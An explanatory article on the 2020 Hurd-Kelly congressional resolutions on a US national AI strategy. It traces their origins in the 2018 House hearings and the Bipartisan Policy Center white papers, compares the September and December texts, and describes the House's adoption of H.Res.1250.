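# The Hurd–Kelly Resolution on a US National AI Strategy (2020)

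## Where the resolution came from

House Concurrent Resolution 116 (H.Con.Res.116) was a non-binding statement of principles to guide a US national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). Representatives Will Hurd, a Republican from Texas, and Robin Kelly, a Democrat from Illinois, introduced it on 16 September 2020. It never left committee, but the House adopted a revised version, H.Res.1250, without objection on 8 December 2020, as the Congressional Record shows.

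### What a resolution can do

The September text was a concurrent resolution (H.Con.Res. when it starts in the House), which both chambers of Congress must pass. It offered a "sense of Congress", a formal statement of what Congress thinks. A bill normally needs the President's signature to become law, but a concurrent resolution does not go to the President, and it does not become law when it only states an opinion. The December text was a simple resolution (H.Res.), which needs only one chamber. It gives the sense of the House and does not commit the Senate to anything.

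Statements of this kind neither require action nor provide money. They remain opinions without legal force even when Congress includes them in a bill that becomes law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Sense of" Resolutions and Provisions* (2016). Federal agencies still watch for them because Congress may change the law if an agency ignores them, and foreign governments read them for shifts in American policy. Hurd and Kelly's text could therefore matter only if agencies acted on it or if someone later turned its ideas into bills and budgets.

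Hurd explained his choice of a resolution over a bill at an online event on 25 August 2020, whose transcript is in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *An AI National Strategy for Congress* (2020). He said that a bill on a subject as broad as AI has to get through many committees, each protective of its jurisdiction, while a resolution can set a general direction and leave the details to separate bills. His model was the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to recommend a cyber defence strategy. He hoped that some pieces of the AI plan might pass as bills before the end of the year.

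LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2020) shows that the House sent the September text to six committees on the day it was introduced, including Science, Foreign Affairs, and Ways and Means. That text went no further, although it had 14 cosponsors, eight Democrats and six Republicans, according to ProPublica's *H.CON.RES.116* (2020).

### The 2018 hearings and "Rise of the Machines"

Hurd and Kelly had by then worked together on technology for about five years. From 2015 to 2019 they led the House Oversight Committee's Subcommittee on Information Technology, as Eversden (2019) noted in *Legislators want to know how the government should approach AI*. Hurd was its chairman and Kelly its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. In early 2018 they held three hearings on AI under the title "Game Changers".

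At the first hearing, on 14 February, researchers and executives from Intel, NVIDIA, Georgia Tech and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence testified. Hurd opened by saying that the series should establish what the United States needed to do to remain the world leader. Kelly's opening statement was mostly about bias. Kelly cited risk scores that some judges used in bail and sentencing decisions, and an investigation that had found the scores inaccurate and biased against African Americans. *Game Changers* (2018), the House Oversight Committee's transcript, also includes requests from two witnesses that reappeared in the subcommittee's conclusions. Amir Khosrowshahi of Intel asked for more federal research money, open government data and light regulation. Charles Isbell of Georgia Tech wanted algorithms that people could inspect and that could explain their decisions.

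On 7 March, government witnesses discussed how their agencies used AI. The last hearing, on 18 April, covered what government should do about bias, privacy and competition. The House Oversight Committee's witness list for that hearing included Jack Clark of OpenAI, then a non-profit research company, and Ben Buchanan, a cybersecurity researcher at Harvard.

The subcommittee's white paper, *Rise of the Machines*, followed on 25 September 2018, according to a client alert of the same title from the law firm Brownstein (2018). Hurd and Kelly (2018) reported in the paper that AI was still immature and would affect the workforce, though no one yet knew whether for better or worse. AI needed masses of data, which could invade privacy or perpetuate bias even when the purpose was good. They also expected it to disrupt every sector of society, partly in ways that nobody had foreseen. The job forecasts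 they cited differed widely, which shows how little anyone knew. A 2013 Oxford study put about 47 percent of US employment at risk, while a 2018 study by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, found that about 14 percent of jobs in its member countries were at high risk of automation.

Hurd and Kelly's chief recommendation was to increase federal research spending steadily. Witnesses had told them that American government funding was flat, and Chinese spending on research and development had, by the figures they used, grown 200 percent between 2000 and 2015. They also wanted more investment in education and retraining, and a review of how existing privacy law applied to AI. They said agencies that used AI to make consequential decisions about people should ensure the algorithms were "accountable and inspectable", which was close to what Isbell had asked for.

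They were cautious about regulation. They recommended that government first check whether existing rules covered a risk, and change or add to those rules only where they fell short. They also said that a widely accepted way of measuring the safety and security of AI products should come before any new regulation.

Hurd and Kelly argued that the country could not keep its lead in AI "absent political leadership from Congress and the Executive Branch". They counted six congressional hearings on AI up to that point, which they cited as evidence of how little Congress had done, and asked for more.

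That count conflicts with a claim Kelly made two years later. In a one-minute speech marking the adoption of the December text, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2020), Kelly told the House that the subcommittee had held "the first congressional hearing on artificial intelligence" in early 2018. Senator Ted Cruz had chaired a Senate hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" on 30 November 2016, the date given in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016). *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, published by Cruz's office, described it as the first hearing Congress had devoted solely to AI. A second Senate hearing followed on 12 December 2017, two months before Hurd and Kelly's. *Rise of the Machines* lists both Senate hearings but no House hearing before the subcommittee's, so Kelly's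 claim is probably right for the House and wrong for Congress.

### Federal AI policy in 2020

Most federal AI policy in 2020 came from the executive branch. The Obama administration had published a National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan in 2016, and the Trump administration updated it in 2019. In February 2019, President Trump's Executive Order 13859 set up an "American AI Initiative". Lynne Parker, a White House science official, said at an October 2019 event that its aims were research, access to federal data, retraining, technical standards, public trust and work with other countries, according to *Bipartisan Policy Center Event on the Future of AI* (2019), notes by the securities industry trade association SIFMA. The administration planned to spend almost $1 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2020, according to ASME's *Reps. Kelly & Hurd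 Partner with Bipartisan Policy Center to Strategize National AI Framework*. In January 2020 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, issued draft guidance to agencies on regulating AI applications. Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to make recommendations. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its next big report was due in early 2021.

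### The Bipartisan Policy Center project

Hurd and Kelly wanted a plan for Congress to go alongside these. They took the idea to the Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC), a centrist think tank in Washington, and announced the project on 24 October 2019 in a press release in which Kelly said the country was "woefully underprepared". Hurd had already mentioned the work at an event earlier that month, according to the BPC's *BPC Announces New AI Initiative*. The event was probably the BPC forum where Parker spoke and Hurd warned that American technological and military dominance was no longer guaranteed.

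The BPC began with four areas: leadership in research and adoption, a skilled workforce, norms and practices to protect security, and a regulatory environment that would promote fairness and privacy without stifling innovation. The first three became papers on research and development, the workforce and national security. By the summer of 2020, the fourth had become a paper on ethics, and no paper was devoted to regulation.

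The work consisted largely of meetings. Jason Grumet, the BPC's president, told the August 2020 audience that there had been about half a dozen, and that the organisers had heard from more than 80 organisations and individuals. The BPC was fairly new to technology policy, and in comments to a federal agency in 2023 it dated the start of its work in the field to this project. That may help to explain why it brought in specialists for two of the four papers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) was its partner on national security, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, was its partner on research and development. CSET's paper, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, describes the project as a complement to the Obama and Trump administrations' work, intended to give Congress actions it could take itself.

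Nine companies paid for the papers, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Acknowledgements for AI Whitepapers*: Amazon, Palantir, Workday, Bank of America, Prudential, Johnson & Johnson, KPMG, Cotiviti and IEM. The same page lists the people who informed the papers or commented on them, including employees of every funder except Cotiviti and KPMG. A Workday executive also moderated the expert panel at the August event. Several of the funders sell AI products, some of them to the government, so they had a direct interest in Congress's decisions on research funding, procurement and regulation.

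The list of those consulted was broad, though. It includes Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a prominent critic of the technology industry, and staff of the American Civil Liberties Union, the National Fair Housing Alliance and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The BPC notes that a name on the list does not mean endorsement. The list also does not show who argued for what, so readers cannot tell from it whether the funders influenced any particular recommendation.

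The BPC effort also overlapped a good deal with the National Security Commission. Schmidt, who opened the August event, praised the BPC's recommendations as very similar to the commission's own and asked whether this was "common wisdom or common delusion". He then pointed out that two of the commissioners, Jason Matheny and Robert Work, had ties to CSET and CNAS, and complained that the group having this conversation was too small. Matheny is also on the BPC's list. Because of this overlap, the agreement between the two efforts is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it separately.

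The four papers came out within five weeks in the summer of 2020. *AI and the Workforce* came first, on 23 July. Hurd said the order was deliberate, because AI would reach every industry and people already in jobs had to be ready for the change. The national security paper came next. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described the research and development paper, *Cementing American Artificial Intelligence Leadership*, as the third in the series. The ethics paper, which the Bipartisan Policy Center's *New BPC Report Explores AI & Ethics* calls the last of the four, came out on 25 August, the day of the online event. Hurd told viewers the resolution would follow in September and asked any members of Congress watching to cosponsor it.

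### Doubts about its prospects

On the day the workforce paper appeared, National Journal's *As Congress pushes 'piecemeal' AI bills, two lawmakers press for cohesive strategy* (2020) warned of "a substantial risk" that the plan would get lost among Washington's many AI commissions and white papers. Congress was already considering separate AI measures. The House version of that year's defence bill carried several AI amendments. The day before, the Senate Commerce Committee had advanced two AI measures, one of which would have put $1.25 billion over five years into a new research programme.

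Two researchers gave the magazine reasons for having a strategy. Martijn Rasser of CNAS called the activity in Congress "very much piecemeal" and hoped the plan would make the two chambers think about their separate bills together. Tim Hwang of CSET welcomed the money but thought lawmakers were not considering carefully enough how to spend it. Neither was a neutral judge of the plan, because their institutes were the BPC's partners on the papers.

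*National Journal* tempered its worry by noting that very few of the competing strategies had sitting members of Congress directly behind them. This one had two, from opposite parties, and a BPC spokesman said that several other members and officials from the White House science office had taken part in some of the process. Such support matters especially for a resolution, which has no legal force and needs people inside Congress to turn it into law. But Hurd was retiring at the end of the year and had less than four months left in the House when the two introduced the text in September. *National Journal* expected the retirement to make it harder to get the recommendations through the committees. Hurd promised to "run through the tape" until the last day in office and to help Kelly from outside afterwards.

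## What the September 2020 text proposed

The full September text is available as a discussion draft dated 3 September 2020, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Expressing the sense of Congress with respect to the principles that should* (2020), on the website of Representative Seth Moulton, a cosponsor. Hurd and Kelly introduced the resolution 13 days later and may have changed some words, but probably not many. The Congressional Research Service's official summary of the introduced version, *Expressing the sense of Congress with respect to the principles that should* (2020), lists four points, all of which appear in the draft in almost the same words. FedScoop's *Hurd, Kelly make final push to create a national AI strategy*, a news report from the week of introduction, describes each pillar of the resolution and also matches the draft.

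### How the text is organised

The text opens with 14 findings, statements of fact or opinion that lead up to the requests. They define AI and list earlier work by the Obama and Trump administrations. They also note that China wanted to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and that Vladimir Putin had said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". Hurd and Kelly then name five principles: global leadership, a prepared workforce, national security, effective research and development, and "ethics, reduced bias, fairness, and privacy".

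The global leadership principle is a single sentence stating that the United States should take a leading role in AI. The other four principles are the pillars, the subjects of the white papers. Each pillar has its own section with more findings, followed by requests labeled "matters to consider". Most of these requests are addressed to "the Federal Government" as a whole. Others are addressed to Congress, unnamed congressional committees, or "national security agencies".

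None of the requests includes a sum of money or a deadline. The only one that names an agency is for the Department of Energy's laboratories to give researchers more access to their supercomputers. Yet Hurd and Kelly noted in an opening finding that eight other countries, including Canada and South Korea, had published AI strategies "with detailed funding commitments".

Much of this vagueness was deliberate, since Hurd meant to leave the details to separate bills. Before the resolution was introduced, BPC Action, the BPC's advocacy arm, explained in a one-page summary that the resolution would propose the pillars and the white papers would offer "actionable recommendations" for carrying them out.

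### Workforce

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *AI and the Workforce* (2020) makes 25 recommendations. It starts from the premise that AI automates tasks, and that people lose jobs when machines take over enough of the tasks in them. It cites a Brookings Institution estimate that by 2030 about 36 million American jobs, a quarter of the total, would be at least 70 percent exposed to automation. The paper also covers a shortage of AI specialists, but most of its recommendations are about people who aren't specialists.

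Hurd and Kelly adopted most of the education proposals with light changes. They asked for more money for existing technology education programmes and for a federal programme, run with private companies, to train current teachers and bring more of them to districts short of science and computing staff. They also wanted degree courses to include "stackable" credentials, which are short industry-recognised certificates that build towards a larger qualification. Congressional committees were to study how to make education cheaper, teach computer science earlier and ease the transfer of course credits. The September text leaves out the two committees the BPC had named for this work, House Education and Labor and Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions.

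Hurd and Kelly asked the federal government to make sure it was not turning away people who had AI skills but no degree, and to study how to hire by skill. They also wanted technical experts to be able to work for several agencies. That idea came from the research paper, in which the BPC had proposed a specific change to the law on moving staff between levels of government.

The resolution's request on Pell Grants is weaker than the BPC's. In 2020, these federal grants for low-income students did not cover most very short job-training courses. The BPC wanted Congress to extend them to "a broad range of high-quality job training programs", including "last-mile training", short courses in the technical and social skills that employers need. Many of these courses were expensive, and the Department of Education did not accredit them. Hurd and Kelly asked the government only to consider a pilot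 programme.

The text omits two of the paper's more concrete ideas. One was the Lifelong Learning Account, which would work like a 401(k), a retirement account that workers and their employers both pay into. A worker would contribute regularly, the employer would match the contributions up to a yearly cap, and the worker would spend the money on training with a career adviser's help. Several states and cities had tried such accounts, but budget shortfalls had stalled them. The BPC wanted Congress to establish them nationally.

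The other was a tax credit for employers that train their staff. The Bipartisan Policy Center argued that the tax code discouraged companies from training workers, because they could immediately deduct spending on research and equipment but only some kinds of spending on people. The September text includes neither proposal, only a finding that lifelong learning gives workers more flexibility in their careers. Party disagreement does not obviously explain the omission, since the BPC reported that members of both parties had introduced bills to encourage training by employers, and the accounts also had bipartisan support.

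Immigration also appears only in a finding that the country must be able to attract the best researchers from abroad. The paper had gone only slightly further on this subject. It reported that more than half of the US AI workforce was born abroad, and that fewer Indian and Chinese graduates stayed with each year added to their wait for a green card. It made no numbered recommendation on visas.

### National security

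The national security paper, which the BPC wrote with CSET, also has 25 numbered recommendations. Many are for the Department of Defense, which the September text does not name.

Testing was one of the paper's main concerns. The military's established practice is to test a system exhaustively before anyone uses it. CSET argued that this fails for machine learning, in which a system learns from data instead of following rules that people wrote, because there are too many possible outputs to check. It wanted to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, the resources to lead work on new methods, and to give other agencies money for the underlying science. Hurd and Kelly asked security agencies to work with outside experts to develop best practices for testing, but left out NIST and the funding.

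The draft resolution kept CSET's advice to start with low-risk uses but changed the wording. CSET had said that defence and intelligence agencies should concentrate on uses where safety was not at stake until machine learning reached "much higher standards of reliability, interpretability, and security". The draft replaced these with "suitable" standards of "reliability, interoperability, and security". Interpretability means that people can understand how a system reached its result, while interoperability means that systems can work together. The change may have been a mistake, but it removed the requirement for interpretability, which CSET had based on how opaque these systems are, even to experts.

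The September text also narrowed CSET's request on trust between people and machines. CSET noted that the evidence conflicted on whether people trust machines too little or too much, and wanted research on how to train operators to place "an appropriate level of trust" in a system. The September text calls for agencies to invest in "promoting trustworthiness" in teams of people and machines, which is a reasonable aim but leaves out the danger that operators will rely on a system when they should not.

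Hurd and Kelly also asked security agencies to consider both "capabilities-based" and "conditions-based" approaches when they assess AI in other countries, but did not define either term. In CSET's paper, a capabilities-based assessment covers what a country already has and produces, such as research funding, patents, papers at leading conferences and the equipment to make advanced chips. A conditions-based assessment covers what allows a country to develop and use AI, including its supply of talent, its universities, how well public and private bodies share data, its privacy rules and its openness to foreign research. CSET thought both were necessary because a country with plenty of data and computing power may still use them poorly if its policies get in the way.

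The largest loss from CSET's proposals in this pillar was on export controls, where they had been very specific. CSET wanted the United States to coordinate with Taiwan and South Korea to keep advanced AI chips from the Chinese and Russian militaries. It also wanted Japan and the Netherlands to join controls on chipmaking machines, with licence applications normally refused. Existing rules set a threshold of 45 nanometres for one key type of machine (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips), but officials had approved most licences, and China had reached 14 nanometres. CSET estimated that consistent enforcement would hold China to 65-nanometre chips, on which training and running AI would cost 25 times more than on the best chips of the day.

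The September text describes export and investment controls as "important policy tools" in a finding that also mentions chips and chipmaking equipment. Under the heading "Export and investment controls", it then requests only that the United States work with allies to prevent "misuse of artificial intelligence systems" by China, Russia and other adversaries, without calling for any controls.

The other foreign policy requests were closer to the paper. Hurd and Kelly wanted the United States to develop common standards with its allies and ensure that their AI systems could work together. They also wanted it to engage with China and Russia on "shared concerns about artificial intelligence safety" and on crisis communications, to make an accident or misread signal involving AI less likely to escalate. CSET had recommended both, and had suggested starting the safety talks with meetings of government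 and outside experts.

The phrase "artificial intelligence safety" occurs nowhere else in the text. Words such as "safe" and "reliable" appear in findings about standards and testing, but Hurd and Kelly did not treat safety as a research subject in its own right. Two of the papers had named AI safety as a promising field for researcher exchanges with other countries, but Hurd and Kelly left that suggestion out of the September text.

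### Research and development

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Cementing American Artificial Intelligence Leadership*, written with CNAS, put unclassified defence spending on AI research at about $4 billion in fiscal year 2020, in addition to almost $1 billion for non-defence research. Its first recommendation was that Congress and the White House immediately double federal spending on AI research, as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had proposed for non-defence research, and then raise the yearly total to $25 billion by fiscal year 2025.

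That meant roughly a fivefold increase in five years. The BPC called it "realistic and doable" because $25 billion was about 19 percent of all federal research spending in the 2020 budget, but that was also a large request for a single field. To avoid taking the money from other sciences, the BPC also asked Congress to raise total federal research spending from about 0.7 percent of GDP in 2018 to 1.2 percent.

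Hurd and Kelly kept none of these figures. In a finding, they wrote that federal research investments "need to be significantly increased". In the request itself, they left out "significantly" and wrote that the government "should increase investments in artificial intelligence research and development and related fields". The Congressional Research Service gives this request in the same words, so the introduced version had no figure either. This made the text easier to support, because a member of Congress could vote for it without agreeing to any particular budget. But almost any increase would satisfy the request, so it was hard to use later to test whether Congress had done what it said.

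The research paper's other 13 recommendations mostly went the same way, as these examples show:

| Subject | Research paper | September text |
|---|---|---|
| Shared computing power and data | Congress should convene a task force to establish a national resource | Congress "should consider establishing" one |
| Computers for rural areas | Congress should create competitive grants for universities to build computing clusters | The government should make affordable processors and powerful computers more widely available |
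| Tax incentives | The Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees should hold hearings | Congress should examine whether tax changes would increase private research |
| Measuring AI | The White House science office should set up a subcommittee on standards and measurement | Several findings, but no new body |
| International prizes | The White House science office should organise and fund competitions | No request |

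The proposed national computing and data resource would be a shared pool of government-funded computing power and data for researchers. It responded to a complaint from universities that academics increasingly could not get the large datasets and computing power that progress in machine learning depended on. In March 2020, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and the leaders of 22 universities had called for a task force to create a "National Research Cloud", and the BPC wanted Congress to convene that task force or a similar one. Hurd and Kelly endorsed the goal only as something to consider, and left out the task force that would have planned the resource.

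The September text cut less from the tax proposal, because the BPC had asked only for hearings. The BPC had listed options for the committees to explore, including faster write-offs for research equipment, larger deductions for research spending, and lower tax rates on income from patents. The September text mentions no options but keeps the emphasis on smaller companies.

Seven of the section's 17 findings concern standards and measurement, and several are taken nearly word for word from the paper. The Bipartisan Policy Center had used GLUE, a set of language tests from New York University, to explain why measurement needs constant attention. Researchers at the university had to build a harder version after AI systems reached the top scores. Hurd and Kelly agreed that tests "will require periodic reexaminations", but they did not ask anyone to carry these out. The section's only request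 on standards is for a voluntary framework on fairness and bias, which matches a principle in the ethics paper.

The resolution kept two practical requests almost unchanged. It called for wider access to the Department of Energy's supercomputers, and for federally funded researchers to make their data public, with privacy protections, so that others could train AI systems on it.

### Ethics

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *AI and Ethics* uses a hospital as its example. An AI system that helps decide which patients get which resources could improve care and lower costs, but it could also pick up bias from its training data and make existing inequalities worse. Someone has to decide whether a doctor must have the final word, what rights patients have, and who monitors the system once it is running. The BPC generally recommended building on existing regulation where possible and matching the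 rules to the risk of each use.

Hurd and Kelly adopted that answer, but as findings rather than requests. Existing regulatory frameworks should be "the starting point", which had also been their position in 2018, and regulators "must consider the level of risk" of different applications. The matching request is for a review in which congressional committees would work out which laws already apply to AI, find the gaps and decide how to close them. Hurd and Kelly did not ask for regulators to sort AI uses by risk or to put stricter rules on the riskier ones.

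In the same list, Hurd and Kelly tell the committees to "enact Federal privacy legislation". Committees cannot enact laws, so the two presumably meant that the committees should bring forward a bill for Congress to pass. This is one of the few places where they asked for a new law outright. The paper also recommended a federal privacy law, according to EPIC's *Bipartisan Policy Center Calls for AI Regulation, Data Privacy Law* (2020), a notice from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy advocacy group. The September text gives reasons for such a law, including public trust and American influence over international standards, but does not describe what the law should contain.

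Hurd and Kelly asked agencies to support research into bias, fairness and privacy, to release government data that was not sensitive, and to publish benchmark datasets, which are standard collections of data for testing systems. The resolution also called for voluntary standards on bias and fairness, but it again left out the paper's request for NIST, neither assigning the agency the work nor mentioning money. The Bipartisan Policy Center later reminded NIST that the center's reports had urged Congress to give the agency "robust funding" for these standards.

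The last request in the text is that Congress support funding for agencies that want to try regulatory sandboxes, which let a company test a product in a limited market under a regulator's supervision. In the findings, Hurd and Kelly presented sandboxes as a way to test products that reduce bias or promote fairness. The request is much broader, covering innovative AI tools in general, so a company could use a sandbox to get a product to market sooner whether or not the product addressed bias.

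### The count of "78 actions"

FedScoop wrote that the resolution "consists of 78 actions", and MeriTalk's *National AI Strategy Bill Clears the House* repeated the figure for the December text. The draft of the September text has only 54 requests, even when every sub-item is counted separately: 21 on the workforce, 11 each on national security and research, 10 on ethics, and one on global leadership. Its 55 findings do not explain the figure either.

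The 78 probably came from the white papers. The workforce and national security papers have 25 numbered recommendations each and the research paper has 14, which makes 64. The total is 78 if the ethics paper also has 14, but that count is unconfirmed. Hurd also seems to have had the papers in mind when he spoke of "80-plus recommendations" that Congress could turn into separate bills (quoted in Office of Rep. Robin Kelly, *National AI strategy resolution could pass during lame duck session*, 2020).

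Even as a count of the recommendations in the papers, 78 is slightly too high because some are repeated. Recommendation 15 in the national security paper repeats recommendation 13 word for word, probably through an editing mistake, and three of that paper's recommendations also appear in the research paper. Without the repeats, the three papers contain 60 recommendations instead of 64. The Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) itself later claimed less than the news reports had. Its *BPC Comments to NTIA on AI Accountability* (2023), submitted to a federal agency, says that the resolution the House adopted had incorporated "several recommendations" from the papers.

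## How the House adopted a revised text

### The September text stalls

On 16 September 2020, the House referred H.Con.Res.116 to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology as the lead committee, and also to the committees on Ways and Means, Foreign Affairs, Education and Labor, Energy and Commerce, and Oversight and Reform. Each of the other five was to consider only the parts within its jurisdiction, for a period the Speaker would set. A committee may hold hearings on a measure, amend it and report it to the full House, but it does not have to act, and most measures go no further.

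LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists no action on the resolution after the referral and marks it as dead. It died when the 116th Congress ended in January 2021. Hurd had chosen a resolution partly because a broad AI bill would have to get through many committees, but the referral left his resolution with the same problem.

Hurd started with seven cosponsors, members who formally sign on to a measure to show support. The Congressional Record (2020) for that day names them, and FEDmanager's *Reps. Hurd, Kelly Push for New AI Resolution* gives most of their parties and states. Four were Democrats: Kelly of Illinois, Marc Veasey of Texas, Seth Moulton of Massachusetts and Gerry Connolly of Virginia. The three Republicans were Steve Chabot of Ohio, Jim Baird of Indiana and Michael Cloud of Texas. Ripon Advance's *Hurd pushes for national AI strategy* refers to them all as the "seven original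 cosponsors".

At an event on 24 September, Hurd said that he and Kelly were "twisting arms" for more cosponsors, according to a FedScoop report that Kelly's office republished. They hoped to pass the resolution before the end of the year, possibly in the "lame duck" session between the November election and the start of the new Congress. Hurd argued that passing it quickly would give the next couple of Congresses a framework for debating the details.

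Hurd also hoped that Congress would later grade agencies on AI, as it already graded their management of information technology. He was at first suspicious of those grades but came to think they "really did change behaviors". Neither version of the resolution mentions a scorecard, though both call for "regular oversight" of the executive branch's AI policies by congressional committees.

The search for cosponsors doubled their number. Two more Democrats, Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas and Don Beyer of Virginia, appear in the Congressional Record (2020) for 27 October. Johnson's support was especially useful because she chaired the Science Committee. The final total was 14, eight Democrats and six Republicans, by ProPublica's count. BillSponsor's *House Concurrent Resolution 116* (2020), which lists cosponsors by state, has only 13 entries because it omits a Texan. It shows two besides Hurd,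 while the Congressional Record has three: Veasey, Cloud and Johnson.

The five cosponsors not yet mentioned came from Hawaii, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania and New York, which had two. Given the party totals, two must have been Democrats and three Republicans. The Republicans were probably Elise Stefanik of New York, Frank Lucas of Oklahoma and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, since all three cosponsored the December text and represented states on this list.

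### A second resolution passes in four days

Hurd introduced the revised version, H.Res.1250, on 4 December. LegiScan's *US HR1250* (2020) lists eight cosponsors: the Democrats Kelly, Veasey, Connolly and Beyer, and the Republicans Stefanik, Cloud, Lucas and Fitzpatrick. The drop from 14 cosponsors to eight probably does not mean that support had shrunk, since members have to sign up for each measure separately and had only four days, including a weekend, before the House acted.

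The House referred the new resolution to the same six committees, which had almost no time to consider it. On 8 December Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to discharge the committees (remove the resolution from them) and have the House consider it immediately. Any member present could have blocked the request by objecting, but nobody did. The House then agreed to the resolution, also without objection, and tabled a motion to reconsider, a routine step that stops anyone from reopening the decision. The Congressional Record (2020) shows no debate between Tonko's request and the adoption.

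Changing to a simple resolution saved time because it needed only the House's agreement. The House could have adopted H.Con.Res.116 in the same way, by discharging the committees and agreeing without objection, but the Senate would then have had to agree to the same text with less than four weeks left before the Congress ended and all unfinished measures lapsed. In exchange, Hurd and Kelly gave up expressing the view of Congress as a whole, and "sense of Congress" became "sense of the House of Representatives" throughout the text.

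Party leaders had probably accepted the outcome before Tonko made the request. By long-standing practice, the Speaker allows such a request only after the leaders of both parties and of the committees involved have cleared it. Kelly also seems to have given her one-minute speech celebrating the resolution's "passage" before the House acted, since the speech appears more than 100 pages before the adoption in that day's Congressional Record.

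Adoption without a recorded vote is weaker evidence of support than a large recorded majority. No member present objected, and the leaders were apparently content to let the text through, but nobody knows how many members were in the chamber, had read the resolution or would have voted for it. Most members never had to take a position, and they had little reason to object to a text that spent no money and bound nobody. H.Res.1250 contains no order like the one in the bill the House passed just before taking it up, under which the National Science Foundation "shall support" research on detecting deepfakes (realistic fake images and video).

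### Two common errors about the result

MeriTalk reported that the House had passed "H.R. 1250", but the adopted measure was H.Res. 1250. Congress uses H.R. for bills and H.Res. for simple resolutions and numbers them separately, so H.R. 1250 is an unrelated bill. LegiScan labels the resolution "HR1250" under its own system, which uses HB for House bills and HR for House resolutions.

The other error is more serious because it concerns whether the resolution passed. LegiScan gives the resolution's status as "25% progression, died in chamber", and wtfvote.us' *116-hres1250* gives it as "Died in Committee". The second label is wrong, since the House took the measure away from the committees and then adopted it. LegiScan's list of actions, on the same page as its label, includes the House's agreement.

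Both sites probably treat the resolution like a bill, which dies unless both chambers pass it by the end of the Congress. Only H.Con.Res.116 died, because H.Res.1250 had no further steps to complete. The Congressional Research Service's summary of H.Res.1250, in GovInfo's *Expressing the sense of the House of Representatives with respect to the* (2020), gives its status as "Passed House".

### What changed between September and December

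The September and December texts have the same structure and the same five principles, and many of their sentences match. Again counting every sub-item, the number of requests fell from 54 to 48, because the workforce pillar lost seven and the ethics pillar gained one. MeriTalk's figure of "78 actions" is therefore further from the December count than from the September one. Ripon Advance reported that Hurd, his colleagues and the BPC had identified the 78 actions, and that the resolution contained the principles behind them. This supports the view that the number came from the white papers.

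The comparison uses the U.S. House of Representatives' draft of 3 September for the September text, but some evidence suggests that the main passages were still there when the resolution was introduced. EPIC's *Reps. Hurd, Kelly Introduce Resolution to Guide U.S. AI Policy* (2020), published the day after the introduction, mentions the call to enact privacy legislation. LegiScan indexes the September resolution, but not the December one, under "Student aid and college costs", which fits the request on Pell Grants. The final wording is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Expressing the sense of the House of Representatives with respect to the* (2020).

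The reasons for the changes are unknown. The House did not debate the text, the committees did not report on it, and Kelly's speech did not mention that it had changed. These were the main differences:

| Subject | September text | December text |
|---|---|---|
| Pell Grants | A pilot programme to cover job-training courses | No request |
| Education | Congressional committees should study costs, earlier computer science teaching and credit transfers | No request for studies |
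| Experts in government | Create AI fellowships to widen the pool of recruits | Keep non-partisan experts who are modernising federal technology |
| Training data | No request to identify it | Agencies should develop policies to identify the data used to train AI |
| Europe | No finding on the European Commission's plans | A finding on its February 2020 white paper, which set out options for regulating AI |
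| Privacy | Committees should "enact Federal privacy legislation" | Committees should "advance Federal privacy reforms" |
| Risk | Regulation "must consider" the level of risk | Regulation "should consider" it |

#### Workforce

The workforce pillar changed most. In September, Hurd and Kelly listed steps the federal government should take on education. The December text lists things from which "national competitiveness" in AI "would benefit", with no one named to provide them. It also scales back some of the items. A proposed new federal programme to train teachers, run with private companies, became "continued support" for existing kinds of teacher preparation, and the mention of districts short of science and computing teachers was dropped.

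EdWeek Market Brief's *House Passes Artificial Intelligence National Strategy That Includes Education To-Do List* said one item called for "new grant programs" to bring AI ethics into science and engineering classes. The adopted wording is more modest, favouring grants that "continue funding" ethics courses.

Other changes made the text stronger. The September text asked the government only to "consider the importance" of work-based training. The December text asked it to "support the adoption" of such programmes and to ensure "sufficient Federal funding" for good ones. Companies and workers who wanted public money for training lost the specific Pell pilot proposal but gained a firmer general one. The same part of the resolution asks the government to assess whether its training programmes can cope with the jobs that AI disrupts. In September that assessment also covered safety net programmes,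 which help people who are out of work or poor, but the December version leaves them out.

The revised first finding on jobs is less positive about automation. In September, Hurd and Kelly had presented the automation of routine tasks as a benefit because it would give workers more time for social and creative work. The December text treats it as the cause of "significant challenges to workers", but predicts that AI will also create jobs. The revision dropped three other findings, including one that called for a "conceptual restructuring of education" around lifelong learning.

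The December text made more detailed requests on federal hiring. It says recruiters for AI jobs should look for an understanding of privacy, information security, law and civil liberties, where the September text had mentioned only ethics and a mix of skills. The December text also names the United States Digital Service, a White House technology team, as an example of how experts can help several agencies.

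#### National security and research

Apart from the switch from Congress to the House, the only change to the national security pillar is that agencies should devote "agency resources" instead of "institutional resources" to trust between people and machines. The text still sets "interoperability" as a standard for AI in critical tasks, where CSET had written "interpretability". This may have been a mistake, but nobody corrected it in the three months before adoption.

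The main research requests also stayed the same and still included no sum for research funding. The edits were mostly to the language around them. "Narrowing the digital divide" became "expanding digital access", and the countries with which the government should form joint research teams were now "like-minded" instead of "allied". The December version also removed the country's "open democratic society" from a finding on why foreign researchers want to work with the United States, leaving only its universities and companies as reasons.

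#### Ethics

The revised wording on privacy replaces "enact" with "advance", which more accurately describes what committees can do. It also replaces "legislation" with "reforms", a looser term because an agency can reform its own rules without a new law. The adopted text therefore no longer clearly calls for a federal privacy law. It also omits the hope that such a law would "create international standards".

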